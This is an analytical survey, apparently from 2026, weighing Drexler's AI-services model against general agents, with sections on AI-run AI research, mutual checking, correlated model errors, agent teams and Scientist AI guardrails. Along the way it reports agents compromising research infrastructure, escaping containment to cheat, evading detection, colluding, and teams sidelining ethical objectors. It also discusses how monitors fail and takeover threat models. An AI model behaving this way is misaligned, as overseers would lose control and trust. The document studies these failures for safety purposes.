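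Agents were weakest at this kind of work. OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", and in the September data high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI.

People may not keep their advantage in coming up with ideas. The staff OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Even if agents do become good at this work, a single agent might do it by holding the whole idea in its context, so their success would not show that the work can be split into parts. That agent might still be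 doing a bounded task.

### Improving AI without a self-improving agent

In chapter 10 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler claims that AI can improve recursively through ordinary technology development, in which people and many AI tools build better tools. Ngo's summary compares this to how science produces better instruments for doing science.

The companies' research in 2026 largely follows this pattern. Researchers give tasks to existing models, which write code, run experiments and find faults. The researchers then use the results to train new models. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies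 partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR also found some evidence of faster progress, which does not necessarily follow from more activity. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

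Drexler's basic claim therefore looks right so far, since AI is probably speeding up AI research without an agent that rewrites itself. But he expected the work to involve many loosely connected tools, whereas these companies use general models for much of it and then replace those models with the successors they helped to build. This makes the absence of a self-modifying agent less reassuring. A model that contributes to so many stages of its successor's development could, if it had a hidden aim, try to pass that aim on, for example by altering the code that prepares the successor's training data. A narrow tool that only chose hyperparameters would have far fewer opportunities to do so.

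Ngo also predicted that unified agents would eventually overtake a collection of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would optimise harder for self-improvement. The 2026 figures cannot show whether he was right, because they come from agents working on tasks people gave them. The figures fit the order he and Drexler both expected, in which services transform much skilled work first.

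### People and the inner loop

In Chapter 24, Drexler addressed the worry that competition will push people out of AI research because they slow it down. He argued that oversight need not impede fast progress. He thought that basic research, which sets the overall pace, could proceed with relatively little human guidance, while developing applications would need more. People could set the direction and watch for trouble without taking part in the rapid cycle of proposing a change, testing it and trying again.

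Formal mathematics already works like this. Peng chose the theorem, and in the November run nobody steered the agents while they tried proofs and Lean rejected the invalid ones. In AI research, OpenAI's September report states that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But people also still step in while the agents work. Over the preceding six months, they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

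People intervened largely because the agents needed help. As agents need less help, people will tend to leave the inner loop, even if no one has built good oversight outside it.

OpenAI had to use its outer controls last summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it added restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that decline, which implies that the total fell by only about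 2%.

This episode partly supports Drexler, since people outside the loop stopped one line of work while most of the computing continued. But they acted only after agents had compromised the infrastructure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not seem to share Drexler's confidence that oversight and speed are compatible. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

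### Bounded work by copies of a general model

The agents in these projects are services by Shah's definition, at least in what they are assigned to do. A helper proves a lemma and submits it, and the Fermat team finishes when Lean accepts the last statement. The lead agent is the closest to a general agent because it planned and assigned work for more than a day, but people chose its goal and gave it the milestones. Its software also sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a machine relentlessly pursuing its own aim.

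The agents are also copies of a general model that could do many other jobs, so their narrowness comes from the assignment and the sandbox. In the November run, each agent worked on a separate virtual machine without internet access, and another program checked every command before it ran. A company that removed those limits and replaced the list of theorems with an instruction to keep improving AI would have something much closer to a general agent, without training a new model.

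AI research is an open-ended programme made up of tasks that each end. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision. At present the company holds the open-ended goal, and people turn it into tasks. An automated researcher that chose those tasks itself, month after month, would take over the work that still separates these teams of agents from a general agent.

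## Networks of many agents: whether the parts check one another

The proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but most work has no such checker. In chapter 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler proposes having AI systems check one another. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they trust none of them individually, as long as the systems differ enough and have competing roles.

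### Trusting the arrangement instead of the parts

A familiar objection is that a superintelligent system asked to help with AI safety might deceive people in pursuit of its own aims, and that other systems asked to evaluate its answer might join in the deception. Drexler replies that such collusion needs favourable conditions, which developers control. His January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and adds limits on communication, which the 2019 list lacked.

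The table gives his conditions and the reason each one hinders collusion. Its last column covers a separate problem, mistakes that several systems make without intending to deceive.

| Condition | Why it hinders collusion | Does it also reduce shared mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems | More of them have to join in | Only if they make different mistakes |
| One objection can expose a bad answer | A single defector ruins the plan | Only if some system notices the fault |
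| Different histories, knowledge and roles | Some systems gain by exposing others | Yes, if the differences affect what they get wrong |
| Limited communication | Systems can't easily agree on a plan | It slows the spread of new mistakes, but does nothing about old ones |
| No memory between jobs | No system can repay another later | No |
| Little common knowledge of the situation | No system knows which others to rely on | No, and a critic may lack the context to spot a fault |

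Drexler thinks developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because competing systems will propose better answers and critics will catch the poor ones. In the 2025 essay, he applies the same idea to large projects. He would organise them like the Moon missions, with competing AI systems advising the people who choose between plans.

A harder version of the objection is that superintelligent systems might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could infer that the others exist and reason as it does. Drexler answers that such a system would also infer that systems unlike itself exist, including judges with opposing roles, and would see that deception is risky. This is a good answer if the judges are different, but a system judged by a copy of itself would be correct to infer that the judge reasons as it does.

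Whether AI systems can check one another therefore depends on their diversity, which matters more for catching mistakes than for preventing collusion. Restricting communication can disrupt collusion, but two systems that learned the same falsehood in training will repeat it even if they never communicate.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half the time they share one outcome, so that either all of them catch the fault or all of them miss it. The share of faults that gets past all three is

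0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

This is about fifty times as many, even though each checker is as good as before. Adding more checkers barely helps, and even ten would miss 5% of faults. Better checkers do help, because if each missed only 5%, the three together would miss about 2.5%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

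Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses through this overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

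Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but adjusting for this disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test.

Much larger pools of models can also all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about eight such problems, so pairwise comparisons can understate how often a whole group fails. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen had models answer the same questions in their own words, all of them failed on 12.7%. When a question offers only a few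 options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to be right by luck.

The figure for forecasting is higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Some correlation would arise even among excellent forecasters. If two forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error, even if both reasoned well.

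Voting works well against slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, but not against misconceptions, which recur every time. This difference may explain why voting among copies of one model succeeded in the controlled contests between agents, despite the results above. Programming involves both kinds of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs and often found the same underlying fault behind different patterns of failed tests.

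### Ancestry, accuracy and the value of a critic

Descent from a few foundation models explains part of the overlap. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that an insurer who buys from several vendors has not spread this risk if all their products rest on one model. (The same arrangement lets one repair benefit everybody.)

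But models with no known common ancestor also fail together. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Counting providers or model families may therefore overstate a system's diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns. More accurate models also shared a larger portion of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. The total number of shared mistakes can still fall, because better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model catches a smaller portion of the mistakes the first one makes.

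Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of accuracy from that of diversity. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Choosing a more diverse pair, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using checkers that each accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

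Mixing real model families gave even less benefit than this. The team tested 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a checker would learn more from testing it than from knowing who made it.

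Drexler could fairly object that he asked for critics, while most of these studies counted votes. On questions of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. If a lone dissenter can prompt someone to look up the statute, diversity is much more useful than the vote suggests. Dissenters would also raise many false alarms, though, and someone would need a way to settle each dispute. Critics help most where an objection is easier to verify than the original answer, as with a counterexample to a mathematical claim.

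### Patchwork AGI

In Drexler's design, somebody decides which systems propose, criticise and monitor. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that nobody designed as a whole. The Google DeepMind researchers expect many specialised agents to find and hire one another, because a cheap specialist is often better value than the most capable general model. They call the possible result patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence that arises from many interacting agents, none of which is general alone.

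One example is a financial report. One agent takes the order and splits it up. Another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. If agents can find partners in the same way for enough kinds of work, the network's range approaches that of a general agent. The network could also buy narrow services from people when its members lack a skill.

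A laboratory that tested these four agents separately would correctly find that none of them could produce the report. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 100 agents can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The network can also change after testing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better orchestrator could suddenly make the network more capable without anyone training a new model. People can also divide harmful work among several services that each look harmless.

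They would therefore monitor the network itself. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that any group of agents can complete and look for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information, since these clusters might be forming a stable core.

The paper's main proposal is to have agents trade inside a controlled market. An agent that wanted work would register an identity tied to a legal owner and declare a role, such as data analyst, that limited which tools and databases it could use. For risky jobs it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an overseer found it malicious or negligent. Agents that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a fee. Gates would control what left the market, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged. The plan also includes minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring by people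 and software, and outside rules on liability, insurance and concentrations of power.

Tomašev and colleagues offer a hypothesis and a design but test neither with an experiment. Part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that most models could handle only software tasks of under three hours, but single agents now finish about a week of human work. The largest teams described so far, such as the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, are copies of one general model rather than a patchwork of narrow ones. General ability may well arrive in a single model first. The market rules would still be useful then, because such models would also trade and collaborate.

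The four layers of protection are robust together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, as Tomašev and colleagues themselves state. The measurements of shared error make that condition doubtful for every layer that relies on a language model. If an AI judge shares a misconception with the agent it evaluates, it will approve the work and release the deposit. Spending limits, gates and legal liability do not depend on a model's knowledge, so they are more likely to fail at different times. The same reasoning applies to Drexler's checkers, where a proof checker or a laboratory measurement may add more independence than a tenth language model.

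### How one error spreads

Agents that start with different beliefs can end up sharing an error by reading each other's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Spark to Fire*, using six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent relied on it, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-control role.

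Their model of the process resembles the spread of an infection. If each colleague who repeats a claim has a chance *β* of persuading an agent in one round, and *n* colleagues repeat it, the agent adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)^*n*

In teams where everyone reads everyone else, *β*, the chance that one colleague persuades an agent of a claim, was estimated at 0.37. Three colleagues would then persuade the agent 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of the time, although all three may have got the claim from the same source.

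How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In one framework built around a supervisor, an error planted with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of it. The best place for a check is therefore at the supervisor, where a mistake spreads furthest.

The experiment was a harsh test, since agents have good reason to believe their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim into the conversation, it mostly failed to spread. Ordinary chains of agents can even remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents built on three different models, with each agent refining the previous one's answer. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, with small losses in quality. An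 agent can improve a message if it treats it as a draft, but will pass errors along if it builds on the message as fact.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that used the measured responses of single agents to predict how groups of them would behave, which researchers can rarely do with people. Tests of individual agents are therefore more useful if they include how an agent responds to its neighbours.

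### A team that leaves out its objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a failure that arises from the system as a whole. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. Ten tasks involved writing a consultancy's business proposal for a client whose aims invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. The other two were software tasks. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views, and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

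With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than the single agent did but followed Anthropic's published guidelines less closely. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main automated scores.

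The teams' messages help explain the rest. Agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not consider ethics, while a single agent saw the whole request. Some team members did object or refuse, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from those who had gone along. This could happen without any agent aiming for an unethical result. Each wrote to whoever would help with its part, and the team as a whole worked around the obstacles to its goal. This is a small example of the tropisms that Drexler expected in systems of services.

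Reviewers in the software teams could reject work but tended to run the existing tests and approve it. In one case, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although its own algorithm had been more balanced.

With a newer model, Opus 4.5, most of the problem disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

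| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly even when working alone. So the effect is not universal, but developers can't assume that a team will behave as well as its members do.

Varying the teams' size and hierarchy across 90 arrangements made little difference. This counts only partly against Drexler's trust in structure, because the agents all ran the same model and worked toward one goal, whereas he wanted adversarial roles. But his claim that a single critic can disrupt a deception holds only if the critic's objection reaches someone who can stop the work and has a reason to listen.

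### Who caused it

When a team fails, people need to know which part to fix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes failures with an incomplete record from those in which the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. It also describes "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, with no single decisive step. Better records would not help in such cases, and the participating agents are responsible together. Tomašev and colleagues cite company law as a precedent, because a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault.

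Even when one step decides a failure, software often can't find it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who had experts annotate failure logs from 127 teams of agents. The best automated method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Those methods are now old, but *CoLFA* (November 2026) still describes limited accuracy on long, cluttered records.

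### What an outsider can still see

Drexler promised that people could watch what passes between a system's parts even if they could not understand the parts themselves. Language models have made this easier in one respect, because agents usually write to each other in ordinary language. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that people can therefore observe the group's behaviour directly.

People can't easily check the agents' messages because there is so much text. If each of 1,000 agents wrote 1,000 words an hour, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one hour's output. AI systems can do the reading, but they may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the messages. Agents also reword an error as they repeat it, so searching for the original sentence may not show where it spread. To address this, Xie and colleagues split every message into separate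 claims and recorded where each came from. Their system checked doubtful claims before passing them on, and kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends tracking the origin of claims.

People can see much less of what services tell one another if the services exchange internal vectors, as Drexler thought they might. Gorbett and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether people could read such vectors, although they studied activations inside single models, not messages between agents. When they asked two models directly, both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. With probes on the models' activations, the rate fell to 9.1%. This suggests that people can extract information from vectors, sometimes more accurately than by asking the model.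 But the rate fell only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. Someone reading a paragraph can notice something they were not looking for, but a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones would not reveal that two services were discussing the client's bank account. Training also does not carry over well to new subjects. Gorbett and colleagues built a detector for false claims that both models had accepted. Given one such claim and one that the models had rightly accepted, it picked out the false one 82% of the time on familiar material but only about 65% of the time on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

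The similarity that makes models poor checks on one another may also make their messages easier to monitor. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's, and they think this may help explain the shared errors. A monitor might use such a translation to read messages between unfamiliar services, though it is uncertain how much meaning would survive.

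When services communicate in text, outsiders have a nearly complete record of what the services told each other, but often can't tell from it why the system went wrong. If the services exchange vectors instead, outsiders can rely on knowing only which service contacted which, when, and how much it sent. To read the content, they need tools that may fail. A record of connections can still reveal suspicious contact, such as a food-planning service contacting a chemistry service at midnight. Developers who want to see more can require their services to communicate in text, but they give up any speed or accuracy the vectors would have added.

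## Scientist AI and other non-agents: what safety is worth if capability falls short

Making services communicate in text may slow them down somewhat, but making an AI non-agentic limits it much more. A non-agentic AI predicts, explains or advises, but has no goals of its own and does not act in the world. Karnofsky's tool AI was an early version of this idea. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a much more detailed version called Scientist AI.

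A non-agent like Scientist AI could be very safe and still protect few people, because those who want work done may use an agent instead. The same would be true of Drexler's services if they turned out less capable than an agent. The value of a safe design therefore depends on how much dangerous work people still do without it.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The user supplies a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and the machine returns a probability:

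P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

The sum runs over the theories *T*. P(*T*) is the weight of theory *T*, which is larger when the theory fits the data well and can be stated briefly. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

Suppose a farmer asks whether a new pesticide will kill the local bees. One theory has a weight of 70% and implies a 1% chance, and another has a weight of 30% and implies a 60% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% = 18.7%. A system that backed only the likelier theory would answer 1%. Ordinary training often produces that kind of overconfidence, because a network can score just as well by settling on one of several good explanations.

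Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum. As of 2025, the methods for doing this had worked only on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that no one had yet shown how to scale them. They expected more computing power to bring the network closer to the one correct answer.

Under the Scientist AI proposal, an AI must have three properties to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. It could output only probabilities, and it would start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. Drexler's services can have goals, such as winning a game, as long as the task ends, whereas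 Scientist AI may answer questions about the next century but must have no preference about what happens in it.

The design also partly answers Gwern's argument that a system becomes more intelligent if it can choose its own experiments. Scientist AI could recommend experiments by how much their results would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a test comes out positive 90% of the time if the first is true and 10% of the time if the second is. On average, the result provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell the theories apart. A test that comes out positive half the time under either theory provides no information about which is true. Choosing the better test requires no preference for either theory. However, people would then run the experiment, and programmers wanted agents because they didn't want to wait for people.

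### The safety case of 2026

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 the group published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), which presents a formal argument that training is unlikely to give such a predictor hidden aims. The argument rests on two design choices.

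Scientist AI's training data separates what people said from what is true. If a newspaper quotes the mayor saying "the dam is safe", the data records that the mayor said so on a certain date. Whether the dam is safe is a separate hypothesis with its own probability. The predictor has to explain the mayor's remark, which he may have made because the dam is safe or because an election is coming. A language model trained to continue the text would instead learn to imitate the mayor.

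The other choice is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people see its answers. A public prediction that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, so a system rewarded for accuracy after release could gain by predicting failure. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset. Later events could enter the next version's dataset, but only as ordinary records. Developers could accidentally break this rule, for example by keeping whichever version customers liked best.

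Even with such training, chance might produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands by training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is how many times training could multiply that share. Suppose a harmful scheme works only if the predictor understates the danger on 30 separate questions, and an untrained predictor has a one-half chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, *R* is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If *C* is at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a million. If *C* could reach a billion, the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

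The argument therefore depends on the sizes of *C* and *R*. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm takes many coordinated errors and training contains no signal that favours them. That is plausible for a deliberate plot but less reassuring about ordinary ignorance, where thirty errors can have a single cause. If a predictor wrongly treated a toxin as breaking down in sunlight, it might understate the danger on all thirty questions. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, although the toxin would do as much damage as if the danger had been understated deliberately.

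The argument also leaves out misuse, attacks through specially written questions, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. The last omission matters because Shen and colleagues found that a group can behave worse than its members do alone. Bengio and colleagues state what a method for sorting claims from facts would have to achieve, but they don't supply a finished one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments the team has proposed to test the assumptions.

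LawZero also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of a predictor's answers if the assumptions hold. But a predictor could still be less useful than an agent, and people choose which to run based on usefulness.

### A guardrail on other people's agents

Scientist AI could also be used without giving up agents, by checking what an agent proposes to do and blocking dangerous actions. The need for such a check is clear from incidents in the months before September 2026. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified.

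In the 2025 design, the guardrail would estimate the probability that an action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if the estimate is too high. The 2026 version compares the danger of acting with the danger of doing nothing, measuring each in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. Suppose the chance of contamination at a water plant is 0.1% if an agent does nothing and 1% if it resets a controller. The reset raises the log-odds from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31, so a guardrail that limits the increase to 1 would block it.

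A guardrail must foresee what an agent's actions will lead to, though it need not be able to do the agent's job. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards. A predictor a year behind the best agents would therefore be a poor guardrail for them, and they are the agents that most need one.

Until a full Scientist AI exists, its proponents would adapt existing language models, which may have picked up human-like aims from their training. At LawZero, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in two different ways. The models could identify which sentence the disturbance had affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect from its own activations that it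 is being trained. That ability would be a problem in a guardrail, which must behave the same way in training and in use.

Scientist AI can also become an agent itself. A user asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, has a program carry out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The predictor remains as disinterested as before, and the loop pursues the goal. This is Shah's plan-maker and plan-executor in another form. Bengio and colleagues propose to have a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but they stress that technical measures cannot deal with such risks alone. (LawZero's own current research includes agentic extensions of the predictor.)

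### Aguirre's rule about combinations

In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed more broadly that developers avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, a self-driving car can be autonomous and highly skilled if it only drives. Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

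Bengio and colleagues come close to this position. They think removing any one of the three properties they identify would prevent most kinds of loss of control, and they accept narrow agents for jobs such as driving. In their own system, they both remove goals and restrict affordances to leave a margin for error.

Aguirre's rule permits many more products than Scientist AI alone would, so companies have less reason to resist it. Its weakness is that it leaves unclear what counts as one "system". The rule permits a highly capable predictor with no autonomy, and it also permits a simple program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. Connecting the two in a loop creates a system the rule forbids, although each part would pass inspection. Regulators would therefore have to examine what people run, as well as what laboratories release.

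### How the share of agents changes the total risk

Let *a* be the share of high-stakes work that general agents do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if agents did all of this work and 2% if services did. The total risk is then

0.20*a* + 0.02(1 − *a*) = 0.02 + 0.18*a*

| Share of work done by agents | Total risk | Part of the safety advantage that remains |
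|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 90% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 60% |
| 80% | 16.4% | 20% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 0% |

Services are ten times safer in every row. If agents are so much better that they take 80% of the work, four fifths of that safety advantage is lost, and making the services completely safe would lower the total risk only from 16.4% to 16.0%.

Even if agents do most jobs better, a non-agent could still be very useful as a guardrail on them. If the guardrail prevented half of the disasters that agents would otherwise cause, the total risk when agents do 80% of the work would fall to 8.4%. Shifting work from agents to services would achieve the same reduction only if the agents' share fell to about 36%.

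These figures may be too kind, because they average the risk over all the work, and one disaster may be enough. Suppose agents run 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If services ran all 100 projects at a 0.1% risk each, the combined risk would be 9.5%. If agents ran 10 of the projects and services ran the rest, it would be 17%, and if agents ran 80, it would be 56%. The risk from agents depends on the number of projects they run, which can grow while their share stays the same. If agents run a tenth of all projects, the risk from those projects alone is 9.6% when there are 100 projects in total, and it is back to 63% when there are 1,000.

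If many real projects ran on the same model, their failures would be correlated. This would make it less likely that at least one project fails, but more likely that many fail at once.

### Whether defences could come first

Both calculations treat the danger of each agent as fixed. In chapter 32 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that a prepared world could reduce that danger. He writes that superhuman services can arrive before general agents, and that people could use them to build defences during a period of "unopposed preparation". Agents that appeared later, whatever their goals, would then be too closely watched and too heavily outmatched to take over.

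The preparation would begin with simulated contests between attackers and defenders. The simulated physics would favour the attackers, while the defenders would get far greater resources. The contests would continue until the defenders' designs could stop every known attack by a wide margin. People would then install those defences before any threat appeared, monitor who was acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and intervene where necessary. Drexler points out that what Bostrom called a superpower is relative. An agent has a hacking superpower only if it is far better at hacking than everyone else, so in a prepared world superintelligence alone would not confer one. He grants that this raises hard questions about who would run such a system and how a divided world would put it in place.

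Wei Dai accepted that services could come before agents but saw no reason to expect a useful gap between the two, since people could immediately use the services to build an agent. Drexler had claimed that agents offer no compelling value. Dai answered that some people would find the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready quite compelling.

Shah guessed that Drexler would deny the premise, arguing that an agent would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that nobody would then need special preparations against agents, and ordinary defence against people armed with services would be enough. Chapter 32 contains no good answer to this objection. The best support Dai could find for a delay was Drexler's remark that general agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah thought this might refer to very long-term planning, which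 the training methods of the time did not obviously produce. Dai noted that Drexler already assumes in chapter 27 that services can advise on long-term strategy.

Later developments support Dai's view. The same model can now provide a bounded service or act more like a general agent, depending largely on its instructions and permissions, so an interval that depended on a missing breakthrough now looks short.

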